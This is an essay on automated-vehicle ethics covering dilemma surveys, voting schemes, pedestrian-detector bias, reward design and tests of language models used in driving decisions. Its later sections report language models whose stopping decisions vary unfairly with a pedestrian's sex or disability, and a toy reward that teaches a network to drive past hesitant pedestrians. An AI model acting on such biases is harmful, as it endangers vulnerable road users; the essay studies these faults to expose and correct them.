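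*According to Whose Morals?* argues that a vehicle that stops in the middle of the road may cause further collisions, and that braking cannot resolve every danger. In the "tunnel problem", for example, a child falls into the road at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the vehicle must hit either the child or the wall. The article suggests that vehicles should avoid dilemmas as far as possible and follow a limited set of publicly accepted rules when they cannot. The UN conditions come close to this, because they make braking the normal response and allow a swerve that endangers nobody new.

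Even so, braking by default favours people beside the vehicle's path over those in it, whether those in it are a group of pedestrians or a single driver. The usual justification is that people beside the path were safe until the vehicle turned towards them. That is a sound reason not to hit one of them to save one other person, but it is less convincing when the vehicle could spare five people in its lane by slightly increasing the risk to one person in the next. And when the vehicle overtakes a cyclist, there is no emergency to brake for, so its planning software must still assign a weight to her risk.

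## Should public opinion set the priorities?

A planner needs a weight for the cyclist's risk, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Some researchers have asked the public instead. Most of their surveys are about dilemmas rather than overtaking, and people's answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for an automated vehicle to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second survey, average approval was only 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

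Participants still leaned towards the sacrifice when they imagined themselves and a relative in the car. But they did not want to buy that car:

| Participants | Car on offer | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 259, imagining a relative on board | Protects its passengers at all costs | 50 |
| 259, imagining a relative on board | Minimises deaths | 19 |
| 393 | No government rule about sacrificing passengers | 59 |
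| 393 | Government requires it to minimise deaths | 21 |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. A law could require cars to minimise deaths, but most participants opposed one. Such a law might also put so many people off automated vehicles that the delay in adoption would lead to more deaths than the rule prevented.

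The participants were paid volunteers from an online job site, not a representative sample, and they were judging a product that nobody could buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last, because the public had only just begun to think about the subject.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website that collected answers on a much larger scale. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of a vehicle whose brakes had failed and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, the vehicle could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

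The pictures varied nine things: species, number of people, age, sex, fitness, social status, obedience to the signal, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the vehicle had to swerve. Because several of these changed at once, nobody can tell from a single click why a visitor made that choice. Awad and colleagues therefore calculated how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. Being young rather than old raised that chance by 0.49, so when a dilemma set young against old, visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent.

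Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Almost half a million visitors also gave details such as their age, income, religion and politics. These characteristics made little difference to their answers, and no group reversed any of the average preferences.

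Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People here more strongly favoured the young, women, the fit and those of high status, and cared less about sparing humans over pets.

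*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference in any country and 1 the strongest:

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of high status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

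Japan's 0.00 does not mean that Japanese visitors were indifferent to numbers, only that no other country in the ranking cared less about them.

Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and those from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. These conditions help explain the preferences but hardly justify them. If living with inequality leads people to value the poor less, a carmaker should not build that bias into its vehicles.

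### What if people can choose equal treatment?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one group to die and could not ask the vehicle to ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction had created the preferences that visitors expressed. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent also wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

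In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. Describing the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would be just as accurate, and fewer people would probably choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell on some questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the vehicle to ignore sex and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. However, 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

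The reply also contained unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions each, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Their decisions had favoured the young and the rich. On the sliders they still favoured the young, but mostly wanted equal treatment for people of different status. The sliders are better evidence than the decisions, but each one started at the preference that the software had estimated from the visitor's decisions, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle.

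Together, the surveys give good evidence that most people do not want vehicles to consider sex or status. The evidence on age is less certain because the results change with the survey method. The European bans on weighing personal characteristics therefore conflict with public opinion less than the original Moral Machine results suggested.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Awad and colleagues concede that their visitors chose to take part and do not represent their countries' populations, but argue that the results fit known cultural differences and that visitors probably resemble the people who will use automated vehicles first. The second point does little to justify applying the visitors' preferences to pedestrians who never ride in one.

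Even a perfectly representative survey would measure only what people prefer. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two co-authors also proposed using the data to automate decisions. Other researchers use the results as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares people's choices with those of language models. A high score means that a system agrees with the website's visitors, who may be wrong.

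The designers of the Moral Machine never asked visitors to choose between people of different races, so they did not simply accept whatever the public might prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race was itself an ethical choice. That choice was surely right, but the designers could not have got it from the survey. Once they exclude some preferences as unacceptable, they need a reason for including others, such as the preference for sparing fit people.

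Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to a similar step. A group of researchers had argued that because human moral judgements depend on context, manufacturers have good reason to make vehicles follow them. Keeling replies that this conclusion follows only if people also judge well in each context.

Awad and colleagues do not think that policymakers must follow public opinion, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a vehicle sacrifices a child, and want governments that refuse to favour children to be ready to explain why. This is a sensible use of a survey, and public opinion may also reasonably settle questions that good arguments leave open, such as whether a cyclist's risk should count 1.2 or 1.5 times as much as a driver's.

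Considered opinions are more useful here than quick survey responses. Participants in the British workshops on the safety standard, for instance, changed their minds once they understood the benchmark. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. They presented two dilemmas, then altered the details to find out which principles led the experts to change or keep their answers. Interviews like these are slow, but they record people's reasons as well as their choices.

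### Small risks instead of certain deaths

In the Moral Machine, the vehicle always recognised everyone correctly and predicted exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, worries that the whole field could seem marginal if the public comes to think such cases are its only ethical problem.

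People answer differently when outcomes are uncertain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people programmed their own vehicle to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choice depended on the risk of injury they perceived.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied ordinary driving rather than emergencies. Their sample was 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, sex and region. Each participant saw one scene of an automated vehicle driving between two other road users and placed the vehicle in one of 99 positions from left to right. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Moving the vehicle closer to one side made a collision on that side more likely, and the overall chance of a collision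 was lowest in the middle.

Participants moved the vehicle away from the car with more people in it, by about two steps for each additional passenger, rather than simply choosing the middle. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the automated vehicle, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

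Participants also seemed to give a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference could be due to chance. The cyclist's greater vulnerability cannot explain it, since any collision would have been fatal for both sides. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a cyclist might deserve the extra room because she puts other people in less danger.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, which might weaken the social dilemma. The evidence is incomplete, because their German survey asked where the vehicle *should* drive but not which car people would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues had also got unselfish answers to moral questions, but they found selfishness when they asked about buying. Krügel and Uhl suggest a stricter test, in which participants lose money whenever "their" vehicle crashes.

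### Turning votes into code

Krügel and Uhl propose training driving software on the judgements of the citizens it affects. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already built a system of this kind from Moral Machine data. It works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people.
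2. For each voter, software estimates a weight for every feature, such as the number of girls or whether the victims are passengers. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights.
3. The software averages the weights of all voters, so that a vehicle does not have to consult a million models in a split second.
4. In a dilemma, the vehicle chooses the outcome with the highest average score, but only if it has no technical way out and the law does not determine the answer.

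When there were two possible outcomes, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still be inaccurate, since each rests on only about 14 comparisons made by one person. In a test with artificial voters, even 30 comparisons per voter led to the right collective choice only 84.3 per cent of the time.

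A vote can also leave a minority with little protection. Suppose 80 per cent of a town's voters mostly drive and 20 per cent mostly cycle. Each voter divides ten points between injuries to drivers and injuries to cyclists:

| Voters | Weight of a driver's injury | Weight of a cyclist's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers (80%) | 6 | 4 |
| Cyclists (20%) | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 5.4 | 4.6 |

An automated vehicle has to pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car, and moving towards either would create the same risk. With the average weights, it always moves towards the cyclist, so cyclists win none of these cases despite casting a fifth of the votes. They do win some cases where the risks differ. If moving towards the cyclist is 30 per cent more dangerous than moving towards the car, the drivers' own weights would still favour the driver (6 against 5.2), but the average weights narrowly favour the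 cyclist (5.98 against 5.4).

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, proved that under such averaging a minority wins less than its share of disputes, and that its share shrinks as the two groups disagree more. For a minority of 30 per cent, their model gives these results:

| Share of dilemmas on which the groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
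|---|---|
| Half | 26% |
| A third | 21% |
| A sixth | 13% |

Voters can also exaggerate. If the cyclists give all ten points to cyclists, the drivers can respond by giving 7.5 to drivers and 2.5 to cyclists. The average is then 6 to 4, exactly what the drivers wanted. Feffer and colleagues showed that when neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute.

Other voting methods have their own faults. If the vehicle uses the median weights, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one voter at random and using that person's weights gives minorities their fair share of influence on average, and nobody gains by lying. But the town would have a one in five chance of applying the cyclists' weights to everyone.

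*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) looks for policies that voters would approve. In one experiment, each voter is a country, with weights learned from the Moral Machine. A country approves any policy that agrees with it on more than half of the dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. This is a low bar, since a country could approve a policy that contradicts nearly half of its strong opinions.

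Excluding some questions from the vote would protect minorities better. A legal limit on the risk that a vehicle may impose on any one person would protect the cyclists whatever weights the drivers chose. The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built allows such limits, because the law comes before the vote.

### Should owners choose?

Each owner could choose their own car's priorities instead of following one collective decision. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which the user could turn from putting other people first, through impartiality, to putting the occupants first. This would respect people's differing values and make clear who had chosen the setting.

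Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for a mandatory setting that minimises harm for everyone. They thought letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all act that way.

Suppose an impartial setting gives an owner a yearly risk of 3 in a million of dying in her own vehicle, and a selfish one reduces this to 1. Other people's vehicles add a risk of 2 if they are impartial and 6 if they are selfish. Her total risk is then:

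| Her setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 5 | 9 |
| Selfish | 3 | 7 |

An owner lowers her risk by 2 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever the others do. But every other owner can reason the same way, so all the owners end up with a risk of 7 when they could have had 5. A mandatory impartial setting prevents this.

The argument works only if people face similar risks from other vehicles. Somebody who rarely walks or cycles might face a quarter of that risk. Her total risk would be 3.5 if everyone were impartial and 2.5 if everyone were selfish, so a mandatory impartial setting would make her worse off. A pedestrian who never rides in a vehicle would face a risk of 2 if everyone were impartial and 6 if everyone were selfish. A mandatory setting therefore isn't in everyone's interest, contrary to what the prisoner's dilemma suggests,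 but it does protect people who have no say in how owners set their vehicles.

The main argument for choice is that it may persuade more people to use safer vehicles. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which setting they would want in a car they bought:

| Setting | Britain | Japan |
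|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

Few people chose the selfish setting, which suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be less severe than the theory predicts. But when the British participants imagined that a young relative would often be in the car, 57 per cent chose to save the occupants. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, 50 per cent chose to save pedestrians.

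If every automated car had to save its occupants, 47 per cent of the British participants would probably buy one, but about 77 per cent would buy under at least one of the three settings. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and automated vehicles would prevent 90 per cent of those deaths. If 47 per cent of traffic were automated, 577 people would die each year, compared with 307 at 77 per cent. On these figures, the number of people who switch affects the death toll far more than the setting they choose.

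However, the 77 per cent figure combines answers about three rules, each of which would apply to every car. People who would buy a car that saves pedestrians if all cars did so may refuse if other buyers can choose to save themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask directly whether people would buy a car with a choice of settings, and their samples were small and unrepresentative. They suggest that governments could allow a choice at first and impose a single setting once most human-driven cars are off the road.

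European law already rules out part of the knob's range, because a vehicle may not put its occupants ahead of people outside it in an emergency. Owners could choose only between treating everyone equally and favoring those outside to some degree.

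## Can the software discriminate without being told to?

A company can obey the European bans, give every road user's injury the same weight, and still produce a vehicle that is more dangerous for some groups than for others. Its software may detect some people later, or it may have learned to drive from humans who treated certain groups worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an engineer could read the whole cost function without finding the cause.

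The bans on weighing personal characteristics hardly address this problem, because software that fails to detect a child has not weighed her age. Britain's draft principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group addresses it better, because it concerns results.

### Detecting people late

Researchers commonly judge a pedestrian detector by its miss rate, the share of people in a set of images whom it fails to find:

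miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

If the images show 200 children and the detector finds 150, its miss rate for children is 25 per cent. A person usually counts as found if the detector's box around them and a hand-drawn one share more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

A vehicle seldom misses somebody altogether, because its cameras take many images a second. A high miss rate usually means that it detects people late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at that speed, which takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the software detects her at once, the car stops about 2 metres short of her. If it detects her half a second later, the car hits her at about 30 km/h.

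### Skin tone, sex and age

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran the first well-known test of skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They tested eight detectors on American street images showing 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They measured average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms.

| Overlap required between the boxes | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people |
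|---|---|---|
| Half | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Three quarters | 67.1% | 55.9% |

The detectors found both groups almost equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can matter because software may use it to estimate where a person is, but missing the person is much more serious. The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by 17 points, more than the 11-point gap. All eight detectors showed a gap at the stricter setting, but all were tested on the same 100 people.

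A larger study drew much more attention. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from European and American streets. They labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513. In 2024 they revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The new title no longer mentions skin, and the results show why:

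| Difference in miss rate between | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Darker- and lighter-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |

Nearly all of the original skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. In the first version, each missed about 39 per cent of darker-skinned people and no more than 11 per cent of lighter-skinned people. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points. In the later version, YOLOX missed a slightly smaller share of darker-skinned people than of lighter-skinned people in dry weather (3.5 per cent against 4.2). The large gap therefore probably came from the first evaluation, not the detectors. People have continued to cite the old figure since the correction. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traces a claim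 about bias in Waymo's vehicles back to the first version.

The evidence for an age gap is much stronger, since every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap remained in more accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed about 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children, so a child was five times as likely to go undetected. PRNet, the worst, missed 44 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children.

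Li and colleagues attribute the age gap largely to size, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance and detectors are worse at finding small objects. The images showed only 591 children, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap barely changed when the researchers removed four-fifths of the adults from the test, so the imbalance between the groups did not cause it.

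The gaps were wider at night than by day. In the first version, detectors missed men and women about equally by day, but at night they missed 40 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men. They also missed 68 per cent of children at night, against 42 per cent of adults. The later version still reports wider gaps at night.

### Hidden knees and missing wheelchairs

More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of posture by testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse with people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight, or who appeared from the side. The side view is the most worrying because vehicles usually see people from the side when they cross in front.

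Hiding a person's legs did more damage than hiding the head or upper body. How much more depended on how confident the software had to be before it accepted a detection. These are the results for Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the test:

| Confidence threshold | People missed | Extra misses when the right knee is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6 points |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 6.8 points |
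| 0.5 | 8.1% | 9.6 points |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 12.6 points |

The same threshold applies to everyone, but raising it makes the detector much less reliable for people behind parked cars. A parked car hides more of a child or a wheelchair user than of a standing adult.

Researchers often cannot calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) notes that the main driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, do not separate pedestrians who use wheelchairs, canes or walkers from those who don't. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) reports that such datasets also contain too few children and disabled people.

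Liu and colleagues made their own dataset of more than 28,000 images, with nine categories such as "cane user" and "person pushing an empty wheelchair". The best of seven detectors reached an average precision of only 49.5 per cent, but detectors also lost points for confusing one category with another, even though a vehicle should brake for all of them. The people in the images were graduate students simulating the use of mobility aids in a car park, filmed from a four-metre pole, so the result is weak evidence of what a vehicle would miss in traffic.

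In November 2026, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* reported that every model it tested recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. The test set had only 47 images of powered wheelchairs, after the researchers removed 75 images from the PMMA dataset that were labelled "powered" although the dataset's own description called the chairs self-propelled. The models also had to identify the type of chair, not detect its user beside a road. There are good reasons to suspect that vehicles detect wheelchair users less well, but nobody has yet measured the gap properly.

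### From a detector to a vehicle

None of these tests used a complete automated vehicle. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classed the first version of the study by Li and colleagues as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that deployed systems probably had similar faults, though it noted that companies did not use the same software. Inferring faults in deployed systems from the software tested is a large step.

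Many vehicles combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone affect it much less, though a child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult. This protection is weaker in a system like Tesla's, which relies on camera images.

Vehicles also track people from one image to the next. In dry weather, the detectors in the later version of Li and colleagues' study missed an average of 39 per cent of children and 18 per cent of adults. If misses in successive images were unrelated, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be 0.9 per cent for a child and 0.02 per cent for an adult, making the child about fifty times as likely to go undetected. In reality, whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next, so long runs of misses are more likely for both groups and the ratio between them is smaller.

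The record of deployed fleets is more reassuring. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's vehicles had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers had on comparable roads. A fleet that regularly overlooked children could hardly have achieved this, because children are too large a share of pedestrians.

Even when injuries fall overall, they can rise for a small group. Imagine that human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians where the fleet injured 7. If 20 of the 100 would have been children, the fleet is safer for children even if all 7 of its victims were children. But if only 2 of the 100 would have been wheelchair users, the fleet could have injured 7 of them, more than three times as many, and still reported a 93 per cent fall. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the overall figure cannot rule it out.

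Children have also become a specific concern for regulators. In 2026 NHTSA, the American regulator, asked Waymo how it identifies school zones, how it determines the speed limit there, and whether its approach varies from place to place.

### Habits copied from human drivers

Even if a vehicle detects everyone equally well, it may not treat them equally. A learned driving policy starts by imitating people, and people do not yield to everyone alike. In Portland, Oregon, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three White men in their twenties take turns at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. The men wore identical clothes and had similar builds. Goddard and colleagues' 2014 report gives the results of 88 crossings:

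| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Average number of cars that passed | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Had to let two or more cars pass | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average wait | 7.4 s | 9.8 s |

The difference for the first driver could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Most of the gap arose after the first car failed to stop, and the researchers suggest that later drivers may have copied the first. The experiment used only six pedestrians at one crosswalk, so some of the difference might come from the particular men, despite the effort to match them. It is good evidence that such a habit exists, but only weak evidence of how large the effect is.

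A network can learn this without a label for race, from skin tone in the camera images or from something correlated with it, such as the neighbourhood. Depending on how it turns examples into actions, it can then copy the human bias, exaggerate it or remove it. A network that has learned the Portland figures for the first driver exactly will copy the difference if it stops as often as the humans did. If it always takes the more common action, it will stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian, because the humans stopped more than half the time for White pedestrians (55.6 per cent) and less than half the time for Black pedestrians (48.8 per cent). If the figures had been 90 and 80 per cent, the same network would have stopped for everyone.

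Training only on drivers who obey the rules, as Britain's draft principles want represented in data about human driving, would not filter out the habit. The drivers who passed these men broke no law, because Oregon requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, and the men were waiting at the kerb.

An ADS may not have inherited the habit, because developers choose which driving to imitate, and later training may overwrite what a network learned from it. Nobody appears to have repeated the Portland experiment with automated vehicles, although it would be fairly easy in a city where they already operate.

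### What simulated practice rewards

After training a network to imitate human drivers, developers often let it practise in simulation, where it earns or loses points. This stage can correct habits copied from humans but can also introduce new ones. In a simple example, the network loses 1 point for each second of delay and 500 for a collision, and stopping at a crosswalk delays it by 5 seconds. Some simulated pedestrians often step out in front of an approaching car, while others hesitate.

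| Pedestrian | Chance of a collision if the vehicle drives on | Expected loss if it drives on | Loss if it stops | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2% | 10 | 5 | Stop |
| Hesitant | 0.5% | 2.5 | 5 | Drive on |

The network learns to yield to people who force their way across and to drive past people who wait. If older or blind pedestrians hesitate more, they will wait longer, even though neither age nor disability is part of the reward. Adding a penalty of 3 points for passing anyone who is waiting to cross raises the loss for driving past the hesitant pedestrian to 5.5, and the network then learns to stop for both kinds of pedestrian.

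The developers of the simulation also choose how its pedestrians behave. If they program everyone to stay on the kerb until the road is clear, the network can avoid collisions without ever stopping for anybody. Real pedestrians are less patient, and Goddard and colleagues warn that people whom drivers repeatedly ignore may start crossing in unsafe conditions.

### Driving models that use language

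Some recent research systems use a language model to help decide what a vehicle should do, because its general knowledge, or "common sense", may help in situations missing from the driving data. But the model learns this knowledge from human writing and pictures, along with the prejudices in them.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 3,157 written traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. It repeated each scene with one detail changed, such as the pedestrian's sex, religion or disability, and asked the models whether the car should stop.

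| Model | Share of scenes in which it chose to stop |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% with no sex given, 61% for a woman, 10% for a "paralysed" pedestrian |
| Llama-3.1 | 95% for a "paralysed" pedestrian, at least 99.6% for every other description of disability |
| Mistral | 98% for a woman, 97% for a man |
| GPT-4o | High throughout, with differences of about half a point between some religions |

Only the pedestrian's description changed between versions of a scene, so the description must have caused the differences. With thousands of scenes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The differences for Mistral and GPT-4o would matter little on the road, but Qwen-3's would be disastrous. All four models stopped least often for a "paralysed" pedestrian, perhaps because they interpreted the word to mean that the person could not move into the road. That mistake in reasoning would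 endanger somebody in a powered wheelchair as much as contempt would.

A second test used models that can interpret photographs, with mixed results. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7 per cent of the people it classified as having the fairest skin and none of those it classified as having the darkest. SPHINX chose to stop for 20 per cent of the people it classified as Black and 10 per cent of those it classified as White. The photographs differed in their scenes as well as their pedestrians, which may explain part of the gap.

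All these models did badly at the task. The test included only images that a model had already classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a car that needed to stop, yet the typical stopping rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. No company could put such a model in charge of a car. Most of the models were small, partly because a vehicle would have to run them on board, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The study shows that general-purpose models can carry such biases into a driving decision, but not that any vehicle on the road has them.

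Other researchers give language models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the website that asked visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer at first because of their safety training. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) told models to answer as people with particular traits, using seven factors including age, religion, income and politics. It also cites earlier work in which some models matched human answers more closely than others.

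*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found that larger models come closer to the visitors' preferences. The relationship follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in a model's size reduces the remaining distance by about the same proportion. This is doubtful progress for driving, because the visitors' choices favoured the young and people of high status. A model that matched them perfectly would have preferences that European law bars an ADS from acting on in an emergency.

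A model can refuse to rank people and still treat them unequally. GPT-4o would not guess the sex or ethnicity of people in the photographs, but it responded slightly differently to written scenes that mentioned people's religion. To find out whether a model discriminates, developers have to test its decisions to stop or drive on.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy, correcting the imbalance in the training data, narrowed the gap only slightly when Wilson and colleagues tested it. Their training images contained 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 789 darker-skinned people. Standard training counts each example equally, so the larger group had about three and a half times as much influence on what the detector learned. When the researchers tripled the weight of the darker-skinned examples, the detector's score on the stricter measure rose from 53.5 to 58.3 per cent for darker-skinned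 people and from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent for lighter-skinned people. This reduced the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and multiplying the weight by ten did no better.

More training images of children may be of limited help, because a distant child still fills few pixels. Sharper cameras would give the detector more detail, but the vehicle's computer would have to process more data in the same fraction of a second. Li and colleagues suggest brightening nighttime images and raising their contrast before the detector receives them.

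Testing each group separately reveals gaps that an average hides, but it requires a large sample. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming a five-point difference in precision would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians, all large enough in the image for someone to judge their skin tone. With smaller images, the same annotator gave different answers on different occasions. Such tests also require a company to record the traits that its vehicles must not base decisions on. Safety features can also interfere with testing. Yoldas and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of the photograph test because it refused to guess people's traits.

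Extra sensors make vehicles less dependent on ordinary cameras, but they also make each vehicle more expensive. Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they work in the dark. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) uses them at traffic lights instead of on vehicles. This spreads the cost over all traffic but protects people only at equipped junctions. A new sensor also needs its own training data. Yoldas and colleagues cite a study in which detectors that combined thermal and ordinary images performed poorly in new scenes because their training data was unbalanced.

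For systems that use language, developers could delete personal details before the model decides. This is a realistic precaution, because the model that Yoldas and colleagues used to describe their photographs mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times unprompted. On average, models stopped more often without such details, although Mistral stopped less often when the sex was missing. Developers should still keep details that affect how a vehicle needs to respond, such as that a pedestrian is blind and cannot see it coming, or uses a walker and needs longer to cross.

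Developers can also write a rule that overrides the learned policy, including any habits copied from human drivers, such as one requiring the vehicle to stop for anyone waiting within a metre of a marked crosswalk. The rule would apply equally to bold and hesitant pedestrians. But the vehicle would also stop for people who are chatting or waiting for a bus, delaying its passengers and the traffic behind. If the developers add an exception for people who do not seem to want to cross, the software has to judge intentions again, and it may judge some groups less accurately than others. The rule also works only if the vehicle detects the person, so a company that adopts it still needs to know how often its vehicles miss children and wheelchair users.

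## How can outsiders find and correct the choices in the code?

A company can check how often its vehicles fail to detect children, because it has the software, the logs and the training data. Regulators, courts and citizens have to rely on what the company files for approval, what the vehicle records, how it behaves in tests and what the whole fleet does on the road.

### What a company files for approval

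In the EU, a manufacturer applying for type approval has to describe its system's functions, sensors and software architecture, the scenarios it tested, and how uncertain the results are. On the European Commission's form, it also has to explain how it determined the system's "logic". This is the closest the form comes to covering how the vehicle makes decisions, but a general description would probably be enough. The form has no entry for the weights in the cost function, the rewards used in training, or whose driving a network learned to imitate. The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for what is safe enough, although it has to consider crash data and the performance of competent and careful drivers where such data exist.

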